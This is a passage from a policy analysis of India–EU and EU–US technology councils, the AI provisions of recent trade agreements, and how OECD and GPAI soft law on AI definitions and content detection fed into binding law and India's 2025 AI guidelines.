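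Even this success is incomplete. In July 2026 ministers agreed to continue technical work on mutual recognition, so the exporter probably can't rely on it yet. It is also hard to say how much credit the council deserves, because leaders announced the arrangement at their summit. But officials now have a signed document and a defined technical task to finish.

The clearest financial result is the EUR 60 million from Horizon Europe and matching Indian funds. It pays for research on recycling electric-vehicle batteries, tracking and reducing plastic litter in the sea, and making hydrogen from organic waste. Jaishankar reported in July 2026 that work in these areas had reached "pilot-scale validation", meaning modest-sized tests outside the laboratory. Commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said that day that the two sides were "mobilising" EUR 60 million, but this was the same money announced in the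 February 2025 statement.

Cooperation on electric vehicle charging grew out of routine contact between engineers. In January 2024, Indian experts trained at an EU laboratory in Ispra, Italy, in how to test whether vehicles and chargers work together without electrical interference. Specialists from both sides then held a workshop in Pune on standards and testing. Ministers agreed in February 2025 to explore common standards, and in July 2026 they decided to create a hub for charging technology. Zaharieva wants the hub to align standards so that producers on each side can enter the other's market more easily.

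India's association with Horizon Europe shows that a promise to "explore" something can lead to a result quickly. Leaders made that promise in January 2026. Ministers announced formal negotiations in July, and the two sides had finished them by early November, according to *Ahead of PM Modi's visit, India, EU conclude negotiations* (Jacob, 2026). Once the remaining procedures are complete, Indian researchers will be able to receive EU funding directly and lead joint projects.

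This may do more for joint AI research than any of the council's passages on AI, because India and the EU plan to use the programme for digital technology, among other fields. Indian and European teams could then propose AI projects themselves without waiting for ministers to choose one.

### Why AI has produced less

Funding explains part of the difference. The hydrogen and battery projects could use an existing research budget, with a normal process of calls, applications and grants, while the AI passage in the 2025 statement had no budget. But the passage on electronic signatures had no budget either, and officials still produced an arrangement within a year.

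A clearer task probably mattered more. Engineers can check whether an Indian charger works with a European car, and lawyers can check whether a court would accept a signature. Officials have no such test for "trustworthy AI". They would first have to choose a kind of system, a use and a standard of performance, none of which the 2025 statement specifies. They can easily follow the instruction to exchange information on open research questions, but it is hard to complete that task.

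The European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission are also an awkward match. The European office needs evidence about whether companies comply with the AI Act, while the Mission focuses more on computing power, data and useful applications. They can learn from each other, but the India AI Safety Institute looks like a better partner for testing. Its inclusion in January 2026 may prove to be the most useful change in the series of AI texts.

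This comparison may favour subjects with visible results. Two offices that talk regularly about how to test models may help each other a great deal without signing or announcing anything, and they may talk more openly because nobody publishes the discussion. But without an announcement, the public has no evidence that the promise had any effect. Officials could easily fix this by publishing the dates and subjects of their exchanges.

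The argument that cooperation needs more time is stronger for the AI offices than for the council as a whole. The charging hub took about two and a half years from the training in Ispra to the ministers' decision, whereas the two offices had been cooperating under the 2025 statement for less than 17 months when ministers met in July 2026. But AI has been on the council's list since 2023, and three years later ministers again agreed to explore what they might do.

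### Proposals for change and the planned upgrade

Critics such as the Institute of South Asian Studies have mostly asked for practical projects rather than further declarations. In 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service summarised more specific ideas from outside experts, who suggested drawing on the EU's experience of linking quantum projects across its member states, including through its joint supercomputing programme, and cooperating on digital infrastructure such as 6G.

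The 6G proposal has made some progress. By February 2025, the Indian and European 6G industry associations had signed a memorandum to align their research priorities. The same approach could suit AI, since shared computers and datasets are easier to build and check than shared values. It would do less to address AI risks, because a joint dataset can improve a model without making it safer.

The people who run the council seem to share some of the criticism. Zaharieva said in July that the two sides had agreed in New Delhi to make the meetings practical enough for citizens and businesses to "actually understand why we have it". Ministers told the three working groups to prioritise the agreed actions and report regularly on progress. Regular reports are better than waiting for the next ministerial meeting, but the Commission did not commit in its announcement to making them public.

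In the January agenda, leaders agreed to strengthen the council's "profile and purview", including by giving business a larger role. They also wanted its discussions of economic security to cover protecting research and sensitive technologies. Neither the agenda nor the Commission's account of the July meeting mentions a permanent secretariat, a budget or a fixed timetable for meetings. These changes could therefore give the council more subjects to discuss without more capacity to follow them up. A larger role for business might speed up work on AI adoption, but it would not give civil society groups the regular hearing they still lack.

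The upgrade is due by the end of 2026. Senior officials discussed work in the council when they reviewed the January agenda in New Delhi on 9 November, according to The New Indian Express. As of 5 December, the two sides had not publicly announced an agreement on the upgrade. Prime Minister Modi's visit to Brussels to sign the trade agreement would be an obvious occasion to announce one. He is due there shortly before 17 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *India's Modi to sign EU trade deal in Brussels in December* (2026).

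## Can a bilateral arrangement set AI rules?

The EU's trade agreements with individual partners include binding rules on what governments may demand of software companies, but the EU has found it harder to agree binding rules with one partner on how AI developers should behave. The most sustained attempt was the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which produced a roadmap, a glossary, a proposal for a code of conduct and a link between two AI offices, all of them voluntary, before its ministers stopped meeting in 2024.

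### The EU–US council

The EU and the United States set up their council in 2021. Its ministers met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, or about once every six months. The India–EU council has met three times in more than three years.

As with India, the Commission had to clear each EU–US joint statement with the EU's member governments. The Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that on 29 November 2022 the Commission was still asking them to endorse a new draft of the statement and AI roadmap for a meeting on 5 December. Officials evidently still drafted at the last minute, as they did for the meetings with India, even though the EU and US met more often.

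### The roadmap on measuring trustworthy AI

The roadmap dealt with a practical problem. Both sides wanted AI to be "trustworthy", but they had no common way to measure whether a system was. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the same error rate may be harmless in a film recommendation and dangerous in a medical diagnosis. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set up three expert groups to work on it:

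- One would agree on the meaning of terms such as risk, harm, bias and robustness.
- Another would look for international standards that both sides could support, and build a public online store of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness.
- The third would track existing and emerging risks, using evidence from AI incidents, and work on compatible tests.

The two sides also acknowledged that they might disagree about regulation, including who should assess risks, whether a company should have a legal duty to manage them, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. These are the main questions an AI law has to answer, and the roadmap left them to each side. Even the choice of metrics for the shared store would not "constrain or prejudge" what either regulator did.

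Officials repeated this limit when they presented the plan to companies and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management* (2023), a one-page report on the event, both sides would keep "full autonomy" and the council would "not produce standards".

Separating measurement from regulation was sensible, because two governments can agree on how to measure bias in a hiring tool even if one would ban a tool that the other would allow. But a shared metric affects a company only if a law, standard or customer requires its use. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the council the main platform for transatlantic coordination on AI, but judged that its non-binding nature limited its impact.

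### The shared list of terms

The roadmap's clearest finished product is a glossary. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council issued the first edition, with 65 terms, at its fourth meeting on 31 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. The glossary's introduction, in *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, says that common terms were becoming more important because policy frameworks were emerging on both sides.

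The EU and the U.S. then asked outsiders for comments on their Trade and Technology Council's AI glossary, and in the second edition they added 13 terms and amended 24. The new entries included "prompt", "training data", "deep fakes" and even "AI system", which the first edition had left out, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024).

The late addition of "AI system" suggests that the harder negotiation took place in the OECD, whose members include the United States and most EU countries. They had agreed on a new definition in November 2023, five months before the second edition. A definition that many countries already use is more useful to a legislature than one written by two parties, so the EU and the United States had good reason to settle the definition there.

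The glossary helped officials and engineers tell whether they were talking about the same thing. It didn't require either side to change its laws or any company to change its products. A bank with offices in Paris and New York could use the same definition of "risk" in both offices and still face different duties in each.

### How the code of conduct moved to the G7

The council's most ambitious idea on AI, a voluntary code of conduct, came from the same meeting in Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, warned that the law would not apply for years. She proposed that the EU and the United States draft the code within weeks and invite companies and other countries to join.

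G7 leaders had started similar work, the Hiroshima AI Process, less than two weeks before the Luleå meeting. The EU and the United States both take part in the G7, so they could pursue the code there and include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom from the beginning. On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, along with guiding principles.

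The code has 11 points. Among other things, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, watch for misuse afterwards, report publicly on what the models can and can't do, protect them from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD later built a scheme for companies to report on how they follow it.

This is the best case for saying that the EU–US council influenced the behaviour of AI companies, but it is hard to prove. Vestager's proposal put a voluntary code on the agenda of the two most important governments in the process and set an early deadline. But the G7 would probably have written something similar anyway, since its leaders had already asked for work on generative AI, so the council may have contributed speed and a draft more than the idea.

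The move also had a drawback for the council, because once the code belonged to the G7, the EU and the United States no longer had their own code to develop and check. By their sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, they were emphasising their work in the G7 and the OECD, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. This was a reasonable choice for the governments, since a code for companies that sell worldwide gains little from having only two sponsors.

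### Two AI offices and a change of government

At Leuven the two sides also announced a dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the standards agency NIST. The two bodies would cooperate on tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI models and exchange scientific information about risks. They held a technical meeting in July 2024 that covered watermarks for AI-generated content, among other subjects.

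The link was well timed, because both offices were only months old and still choosing their methods. But the European AI Office was preparing to enforce a law, while the US institute could test a model only if the developer agreed and had no power to fine anyone. They could share a test, but a bad result could lead to a penalty in Europe and perhaps only to a difficult discussion with the developer in the United States.

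The Leuven meeting was the ministers' last. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked the executive order that had guided much of the Biden administration's AI policy. In June 2025 his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on helping American companies compete. It also objected openly to the EU's regulation of American technology firms, which left little common ground for a council built around "shared democratic values".

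| Output | What it changed | What it left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roadmap, December 2022 | Created three joint expert groups | Each side's choice of AI law |
| Glossary, May 2023 and April 2024 | Gave officials common terms | Companies' legal duties |
| Code proposal, May 2023 | Added pressure for a voluntary G7 code | Enforcement |
| Link between AI offices, April 2024 | Opened technical talks on testing | The two offices' unequal powers |

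The council's decline shows a weakness of its form. The two sides could abandon it by no longer arranging meetings, without having to withdraw formally or explain themselves to a parliament. A trade agreement is harder to abandon quietly. To leave the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, for example, a party must give written notice and wait six months.

### The India–EU free trade agreement

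India and the EU concluded negotiations on their free trade agreement on 27 January 2026 but had not signed it by 9 December. That day the EU's member governments authorised its signature and provisional application, which lets parties start using an agreement before they finish ratifying it, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-India* (2026). The EU's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, said it would be signed on 16 December, according to Times of Oman's *India-EU FTA 'ready' for Dec 16 signing during PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026). The European Parliament must then give its assent, and Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026) puts entry into force around mid-2027.

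The European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) lists the agreement's 20 chapters, none of which is about AI. The most relevant is chapter 9, on digital trade. The two governments have published its text, but lawyers could still revise it before signature. The chapter mentions AI only once, in a footnote, but its clauses on source code and data will affect how each side can regulate AI products from the other.

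### Whether regulators can demand source code

Article 9.9 of *Chapter 9 Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2026) bars each side from requiring the other's companies to hand over or give access to their source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a condition for importing, selling or using their software. The ban also covers products that contain software. India therefore couldn't require every European maker of medical scanners to deposit its code with a ministry before selling to Indian hospitals.

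Several exceptions narrow the ban:

- Regulators, courts and official product-testing bodies may require access for an inspection, examination or investigation, to enforce a law that serves a legitimate public purpose. The footnote gives "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as an example of such a purpose. The authority must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.
- Competition authorities may require access to remedy a breach of competition law or, under certain conditions, to open up a digital market.
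- A government may require access to code in critical infrastructure, as far as it needs this to keep the infrastructure working.
- Companies may agree to share code in a contract. The whole chapter also excludes government procurement, so a ministry that buys an AI system can make access part of the deal.

Kushe (2026) argues in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that these exceptions are too narrow. In Kushe's reading, Indian authorities can look at the code only once an investigation or case is under way, and have no clear power to test a risky system before it reaches the market or to audit it routinely. The EU keeps strong powers to scrutinise AI systems at home under its AI Act.

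The concern about timing seems overstated. The exception covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and it lets authorities require access "as a condition for" import or sale, which implies they can require it beforehand. It also names conformity assessment bodies, which usually check products before they go on sale. An Indian regulator with a legal duty to approve diagnostic software could reasonably rely on the exception. A rule that made every software company submit its code for audit, whatever the risk, would be harder to defend.

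Kushe's argument about the imbalance between the two sides is more convincing. The exception protects a regulator's power to enforce its country's laws but doesn't create that power. The EU already has an AI law to enforce, whereas India would need to find authority in its existing rules on medicine, finance or consumer protection, or write new ones. The same treaty wording can therefore give a European inspector more practical freedom than an Indian one.

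Kushe also prefers India's agreement with the United Kingdom, which has been in force since 15 July 2026 according to Jersey's States Assembly (2026). That agreement mentions "algorithmic accountability" and lets authorities require a company to preserve its code for an investigation. Its protection for algorithms in source code expressly excludes descriptions of them elsewhere, such as in technical documents. Kushe fears that companies could use the EU text's silence on this point to keep such documents secret.

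A company would struggle to win that argument, because Article 9.9 protects source code and doesn't mention algorithms. It also doesn't mention training data, test results or records of what a system did in use. An Indian regulator could ask for all of these without relying on an exception to the source-code ban, if Indian law allowed it. For a modern language model, they would often reveal more than the code, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numerical values set during training. The chapter's definitions don't settle whether weights count as source code, so a regulator that demanded a copy of them could expect an objection.

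*India-EU Free Trade Agreement*, by the Indian think tank CSEP, argues that the ban protects Indian technology companies from forced disclosure abroad as well as European companies in India. India exports a great deal of software, so this protection helps explain why it accepted the clause.

### What the agreement leaves out on data

The digital trade chapter doesn't guarantee that AI developers can move data between India and the EU, for example to train a model in one on medical records from the other. India and the EU each recognise privacy as a fundamental right, and each may adopt whatever safeguards it "deems appropriate", including rules on sending personal data abroad. The chapter doesn't ban laws that require companies to store data locally. It only requires the two sides to reconsider, within five years of the agreement entering into force, whether to add rules on the free flow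 of data.

CSEP calls the chapter notable for "what it carefully avoids". India had also been cautious in its talks with Britain. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade* describes provisions that give the UK an opportunity to negotiate data rules if India agrees to similar ones with another trading partner. A concession to the EU could therefore have led the UK to request a similar one.

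Still, India accepted more in this agreement than it has in wider talks. The World Trade Institute's *India - EU Free Trade Agreement* notes that India doesn't take part in the World Trade Organization's group negotiations on digital trade, and suggests that governments increasingly use bilateral agreements to try out rules that they can't agree on more widely. India may find it easier to accept a source-code clause from one partner when it gets better access for its exports in return, but the India–EU council can't offer tariff cuts in exchange for a commitment on AI.

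### Taking a dispute to a panel

Either government could take a dispute about the source-code clause to a panel, because *Chapter 17 Dispute Settlement* (India's Department of Commerce, 2026) doesn't exclude the digital trade chapter. Companies can't start a case themselves and would have to persuade their government to bring one.

Suppose India believed that an EU country was forcing Indian software companies to reveal their code without a good reason. The case would go through these steps:

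1. India asks for consultations, which normally end within 45 days.
2. If they fail, India requests a panel of three independent people. The two sides have 20 days to agree on its members, after which each picks one from its own list and India draws the chair by lot.
3. The panel normally delivers an interim report within 150 days of starting work and a final one within another 45.
4. The final report is binding. If India wins, the EU has to comply, as a guideline within 15 months.
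5. If the EU doesn't comply, India can seek compensation or suspend some of its own obligations, for instance by restoring a tariff, up to the value of the harm.

If the two sides and the panel used all the time normally allowed, the first three steps would take a little over nine months, and compliance could bring the total to about two years, though urgent cases have shorter deadlines. The normal timetable is slow for AI, since a company may have replaced the software several times by the end. But the procedure gives a government much more recourse than it has when the other side fails to follow a joint statement.

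A government can also complain about a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit it expected from the agreement. In theory, India could use this route against a future European AI requirement that kept out Indian software. The panel could recommend that the two sides find a mutually satisfactory adjustment, but it couldn't order the EU to withdraw a lawful requirement. If the two sides didn't find one, India might eventually be able to suspend some concessions.

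The agreement's strong enforcement therefore applies to rules about market access. India couldn't use the digital trade chapter to complain that a European company had released a dangerous model, because the chapter doesn't oblige companies to test their models. Its provisions on AI-related regulation protect governments that want to make AI safer, but don't require any government to do so.

### The EU–Singapore agreement

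The EU's *Agreement on digital trade* with Singapore, published in the Official Journal in January 2026, goes further on data and is clearer on source code, but still contains no rules for AI developers.

| | India–EU agreement | EU–Singapore agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Ban on general demands; regulators may require access to enforce laws | Same approach, and access may expressly come "either prior to or following" sale |
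| Data flows | No ban on local-storage rules; review within five years | Ban on five kinds of restriction, including local storage, with exceptions; review within three years |
| AI as a reason for exceptions | Source code | Source code and data flows |
| Cooperation on AI | Not among the listed subjects, though the parties can add it | Left mainly to a separate Digital Partnership |
| Disputes between the governments | Panel | Panel, under their earlier free trade agreement |

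The Singapore text resolves Kushe's worry about timing because the words "either prior to or following" make clear that a regulator can inspect code before a product goes on sale. India and the EU could have copied those words, and it isn't clear why they didn't. A company might argue that they left them out deliberately, but that argument would be weak because other parts of the Indian clause point to checks before sale.

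The EU and Singapore may not require a company to use local computers or keep its data within their borders, unless the restriction serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary. The listed purposes again include safe and trustworthy AI. Each side keeps its own rules on personal data, but its law must give companies some general way to send such data abroad. India has not accepted an equivalent condition.

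The agreement names the EU–Singapore Digital Partnership of February 2023 as the "key framework" for direct cooperation on AI. The India–EU agreement similarly supports work on digital identities, such as the electronic credentials people use to prove who they are online, "in particular" in the India–EU council. In both cases the negotiators wrote binding rules for familiar trade barriers and left a newer subject to a forum where officials can keep revising their approach.

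This division makes guidance on AI easier to update. A treaty clause written in 2023 on how to test language models would look badly dated in 2026, and amending it would take another round of approvals, while a forum can revise its work at the next meeting. The drawback is that the part of AI policy most concerned with safety is in the document with the weakest obligations.

### What two governments need in order to agree

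How much two governments need to have in common depends on what they want to agree on. The EU and the United States wrote a glossary despite having very different laws. Joint tests also required a technical office on each side, with staff who could compare methods and, ideally, access to the models.

Accepting each other's approvals would be much harder. If European hospitals used a diagnostic system based on an Indian certificate, the EU would want to know that Indian testers had applied equally strict requirements and that an Indian authority could act if the system failed. That would require similar laws and a competent regulator on each side. Under the EU–Singapore agreement, the two sides need only "endeavour" to use arrangements for recognising test results in digital trade, although both have experienced regulators.

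Political continuity matters for all but the quickest tasks. The EU–US experts finished two editions of their glossary within 17 months of the roadmap. But shared benchmarks and risk forecasts, which the roadmap listed as long-term aims, needed both governments to stay interested for years. Given the timing, the change of government in Washington is the most likely reason the ministerial meetings ended, though the US might have lost interest in joint AI rules even without an election. One council is also weak evidence for a general rule.

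### How India and the EU compare

India and the EU differ more in law than their joint statements suggest. The EU has a general AI statute with penalties. India's IT ministry decided in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines that the country didn't need a separate AI law at that stage, and preferred to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The two are therefore unlikely to adopt common legal duties for AI developers soon, or to accept each other's approvals of high-risk systems.

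The mismatch between the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission is another obstacle. For products such as lending software or medical AI, European authorities might do better to work with India's central bank or its medical regulator, which already supervise the organisations that use these products.

The India–EU Trade and Technology Council looks more likely to last than its EU–US counterpart did. Indian and EU leaders have a joint agenda that runs to 2030, and neither side faces a scheduled general election before 2029. In the Council of the EU's *India-EU Joint Statement* (2026), leaders called the Trade and Technology Council the "cornerstone" of their technology partnership. The trade agreement gives both sides another reason to keep talking. During a visit in July, India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, reviewed the agreement's progress with the EU's trade commissioner and, according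 to IANS's *India, EU to build future-ready partnerships that benefit businesses and citizens* (2026), said the Trade and Technology Council complements the agreement.

A realistic first step would be a shared test for one product. For example, India and the EU could agree on how to measure whether software for reading chest X-rays works equally well on Indian and European patients. Each regulator could then use the result under its own law. Neither would have to adopt the other's idea of trustworthy AI, and a manufacturer might avoid paying for two different tests.

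The trade agreement could support this work without any change to its text. Under it, the two sides are to exchange information on a list of digital subjects and can add others by agreement, so they could add AI testing as soon as it takes effect. New binding rules would probably have to wait for the review of the digital chapter, which Kushe sees as India's chance to ask for rights to audit algorithms. If the agreement enters into force in mid-2027, the two sides have until mid-2032 to complete that review.

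## Has soft law from these forums become binding law?

The clearest case of soft law becoming binding is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which shaped the EU AI Act and appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The OECD adopted the definition before its merger with the GPAI, so it isn't an example of the GPAI's influence. The GPAI's best candidate is its experts' proposal that companies make AI-generated content detectable. The AI Act contains a similar duty, but nobody has shown that the proposal led to it. The India–EU council has not yet written anything about AI precise enough for a legislature to copy.

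Soft law can become binding in several ways. A legislature may copy its wording into a statute. A standards body may turn it into technical requirements that a law relies on, or a public buyer may write it into contracts. Sometimes the same governments, or even the same officials, work on both the soft text and the binding one and bring ideas from the first into the second.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

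Suppose a bank uses two programs to screen loan applications. One rejects everyone under 18 because an employee wrote that rule. The other was trained on past loans to identify which applicants tend to repay. Under the OECD's current definition, the second program is clearly AI because it infers how to produce its output, and the first probably isn't.

The OECD's original definition of AI dates from 2019. Its members adopted a new one on 8 November 2023, and CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces it. The table shows both alongside the definition in the Council of Europe's convention.

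| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | Convention, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| How the system works | It can "make" its outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words as the OECD's 2023 text |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three, plus content | Same four as the OECD's 2023 text |
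| Effect on surroundings | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "may influence physical or virtual environments" |

The convention's negotiators had a consolidated draft in July 2023, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), before the OECD revised its text. They produced another draft on 18 December, six weeks after the OECD's revision, and the Council of Europe adopted the final version on 17 May 2024. Given that order and the near-identical wording, the convention almost certainly took its definition from the OECD.

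The EU's route was less direct. The European Commission first proposed its own definition of AI for the AI Act. The European Parliament replaced it with one based on the OECD's 2019 text, according to *OECD new definition of artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a post on a data-protection blog. The OECD then changed its definition while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, with their fifth round of talks due on 6 December 2023. CR-online expected the EU's law to use the new wording. The law firm White & Case describes the definition in the Act, dated 13 June 2024, as based on the OECD's but not identical to it.

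The EU's draft law may also have influenced the OECD's definition. Karathanasis (2023) compared the OECD's revision with the Parliament's draft and found them still closely aligned, apart from the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". Most EU countries belong to the OECD, so they had an interest in a revised definition that suited the law they were negotiating. The OECD's 2019 definition gave the EU a starting point, but by late 2023 many of the same governments were editing both texts.

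The convention's negotiators also overlapped with the OECD's members. Eleven other countries helped the Council of Europe's 46 member states and the EU draft it (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Seven of the 11 belong to the OECD: Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. A government that had accepted a definition at the OECD in November would have needed a good reason to argue against it in Strasbourg in December. This is probably the main way the OECD's wording spread, and it could have happened without a campaign by OECD staff.

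The EU and the Council of Europe clearly reused the OECD's definition of AI in their laws. The definition made less difference than this reuse suggests, because both were going to write those laws anyway and would have had to define AI somehow. Without the OECD, their definitions would probably have differed more. Similar definitions help a company that sells the same software in Oslo and Paris, though it still has to find out what each law requires.

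A non-binding OECD text helped produce the binding definition of AI in EU law. White & Case found that the definition's wording left "substantial doubt" about what counts as AI, and in February 2025 the Commission published guidelines, also non-binding, to explain it.

### A treaty that is still waiting for ratifications

The OECD's wording will become part of binding international law only when the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention in May 2026, but no one else had ratified it by late October.

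The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe member states may be slow to arrive because none of the EU's 27 countries has signed the convention separately, according to the Dutch government's record. Unless more countries join, the three will have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as very small states such as Andorra and San Marino.

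The convention could matter most for countries outside the two forums. Twelve of its 21 signatories, including Georgia, Ukraine and Uruguay, belong to neither the OECD nor the GPAI. If they ratify, their duties under the treaty will depend on a definition that the OECD adopted without their votes.

The convention should change much less inside the EU, because the EU is relying mainly on the AI Act to apply it to companies. A company that already complies with the Act may not notice when the convention takes effect. The EU passed the Act almost two years before it ratified the convention, so the convention can't explain why the EU has a binding AI law.

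### The experts' proposal on detecting AI content

In July 2023, members of a GPAI project on social media published *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (GPAI, 2023). They were worried that people would soon be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had produced a text or picture. That October, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) made the same case in an academic journal article, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. Under both proposals, a developer would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. The developer would also have to offer the detector as a public tool, so that a teacher or a newspaper editor could check whether the model had generated an item.

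The AI Act has a related duty in Article 50. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as Article 52, its number in the draft.

| | GPAI experts' proposal | The AI Act's clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must do | Demonstrate a reliable detector | Mark outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated |
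| Condition for release | Yes, the developer must pass this test first | The clause sets no separate test before release |
| Public tool | Required | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Allowances | Developers may keep the detector's code closed | Only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost |
| Exemptions | None in the basic proposal | Standard editing, minor changes to a user's material, and some law enforcement |
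| Legal force | Personal opinion of the experts | Binding |

Both the experts' proposal and the Act hold the company that builds a generator responsible for making its output recognisable. Under the proposal, a company that couldn't show a reliable detector would have to hold back its model, whereas the Act would let it release the model and argue that it had done what was feasible. Companies could make that argument more easily for text than for images, because text is harder to watermark.

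The Act also allows different methods. Its explanatory recital mentions watermarks, data attached to a file, cryptographic proof of origin, and logging. With logging, a company keeps a private record of everything its model generates, and a detector checks new material against that record, much as plagiarism software does. Knott and colleagues favour this flexibility because companies may have to change their methods as people learn to evade them.

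In the 2024 article, the experts write that their proposal, "along with some allied efforts", had "good traction" in the EU and the United States and was "influential in shaping" new rules. Their evidence for Europe is thin. They explain carefully what the clause requires, but don't show how legislators came to write it, and name no official who worked from their report. They did publish before the EU had settled its text, but so did many others who were calling for watermarks in 2023.

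They have somewhat better evidence for the United States. Two of the co-authors, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified to a Senate inquiry where much of the discussion was about identifying AI content. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then asked officials to review detection methods and write guidance on them. This shows that the experts had access to people in power, but not that the GPAI gave it to them, since Bengio and Russell are famous enough for senators to invite them anyway. Russell also commented publicly on the OECD's new definition, explaining that the word "content" extended it to generative AI. Because a few well-known scientists can take part in several of these processes at once, it is hard to credit any one forum with their influence.

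Some detection tools would have appeared without the GPAI's experts or the AI Act, because companies had their own reasons to develop them. A model that trains indiscriminately on its own output gets worse, a problem known as model collapse, so developers want to recognise and filter that output. Twenty technology companies also pledged in Munich in 2024 to work together against harmful AI content in that year's elections. The Act's clause leaves out the public tool, which is the part of the proposal that companies had least reason to offer voluntarily.

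The experts probably helped make an already popular idea respectable. This limited influence came from them, not from the GPAI's governments, which had no vote on the report. Under the present rules, any government that wants to attract AI companies could stop such a proposal from being published under the GPAI's name.

### What India's guidelines took from abroad

India is a good test of both forums because it chaired the GPAI until the end of 2024 and is a party to the India–EU council. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, mention neither forum. They recommend that India stay active in "the G20, UN, OECD", which may be meant to include the GPAI, since it now works through the OECD. But India had presented the merged GPAI as a success of its own, so it is surprising that the country's main document on AI governance doesn't name it.

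The drafters certainly knew about the GPAI. Their committee included Abhishek Singh, the official who had promised the global south a greater role before India took the GPAI chair. His presence shows the limits of having the same official involved in both, since he could bring ideas back from an international meeting but still needed his colleagues to support them.

The guidelines do borrow two definitions from the OECD. Their glossary copies the OECD's 2023 definition of artificial intelligence word for word, without credit. A passage proposing a national database of AI incidents uses the OECD's definition of an incident and credits the source. Under that definition, an incident has to lead to harm, but the glossary defines the term differently and includes cases where a system behaves unpredictably and could "potentially" cause harm. Officials would have to choose between the two definitions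 before building the database, because only the glossary's covers near misses.

A database of incidents should have been a good opportunity to use the GPAI's work. India was a member when the GPAI approved its common framework for reporting incidents. Eleven months later, the Indian committee called for a "standard schema" without mentioning the framework. It cited Indian research instead, including a paper co-written by one of its members, the telecoms official Avinash Agarwal. India's telecoms standards body had separately drafted a schema for incidents in its sector. India may still draw on the GPAI's framework when it builds the database, but the Plenary's approval has not yet led to visible use in India.

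The EU is mentioned even less. The AI Act has one row in a table of 13 jurisdictions, and the EU appears again in a list of places that let developers mine copyrighted text and data. The committee took its seven principles, which it calls "sutras", from a report on AI in finance by a committee of India's central bank.

Several of the sutras resemble the OECD AI Principles in calling for fairness, accountability, safety and systems that people can understand. One sutra, "Innovation over Restraint", differs in emphasis, saying that responsible innovation should come before caution, "all other things being equal". Vajiram & Ravi, a company that coaches candidates for India's civil service exams, reports that an earlier draft relied more on the OECD's principles than the final version does. The company is a weak source on drafting history, but the final text is consistent with its claim.

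The resemblance also shows why it is difficult to measure the OECD AI Principles' influence on national policy. A researcher who searched policies for shared themes would count India as an adopter, because most of them appear there. A researcher who searched for citations would conclude that India took its principles from its own central bank. Neither method could show whether the bank's committee had read the OECD's text first or had arrived at principles such as fairness and accountability independently. Copied wording, like the definition in India's glossary, is much easier to trace.

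So far, the OECD's definition of AI has only moved from one non-binding text to another in India, but it could still become law. The committee wants to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000 to clarify how it applies to those who develop, deploy and use AI. Parliament would then need a definition of AI, and could use the one in the glossary.

### Why India preferred guidelines to a law

One of the committee's two main reasons for not proposing an AI law was that existing laws already cover many of the risks. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that makes false claims about its AI product can face action under consumer law. Regulators for banking, medicine and other sectors would enforce the rules for their own sectors.

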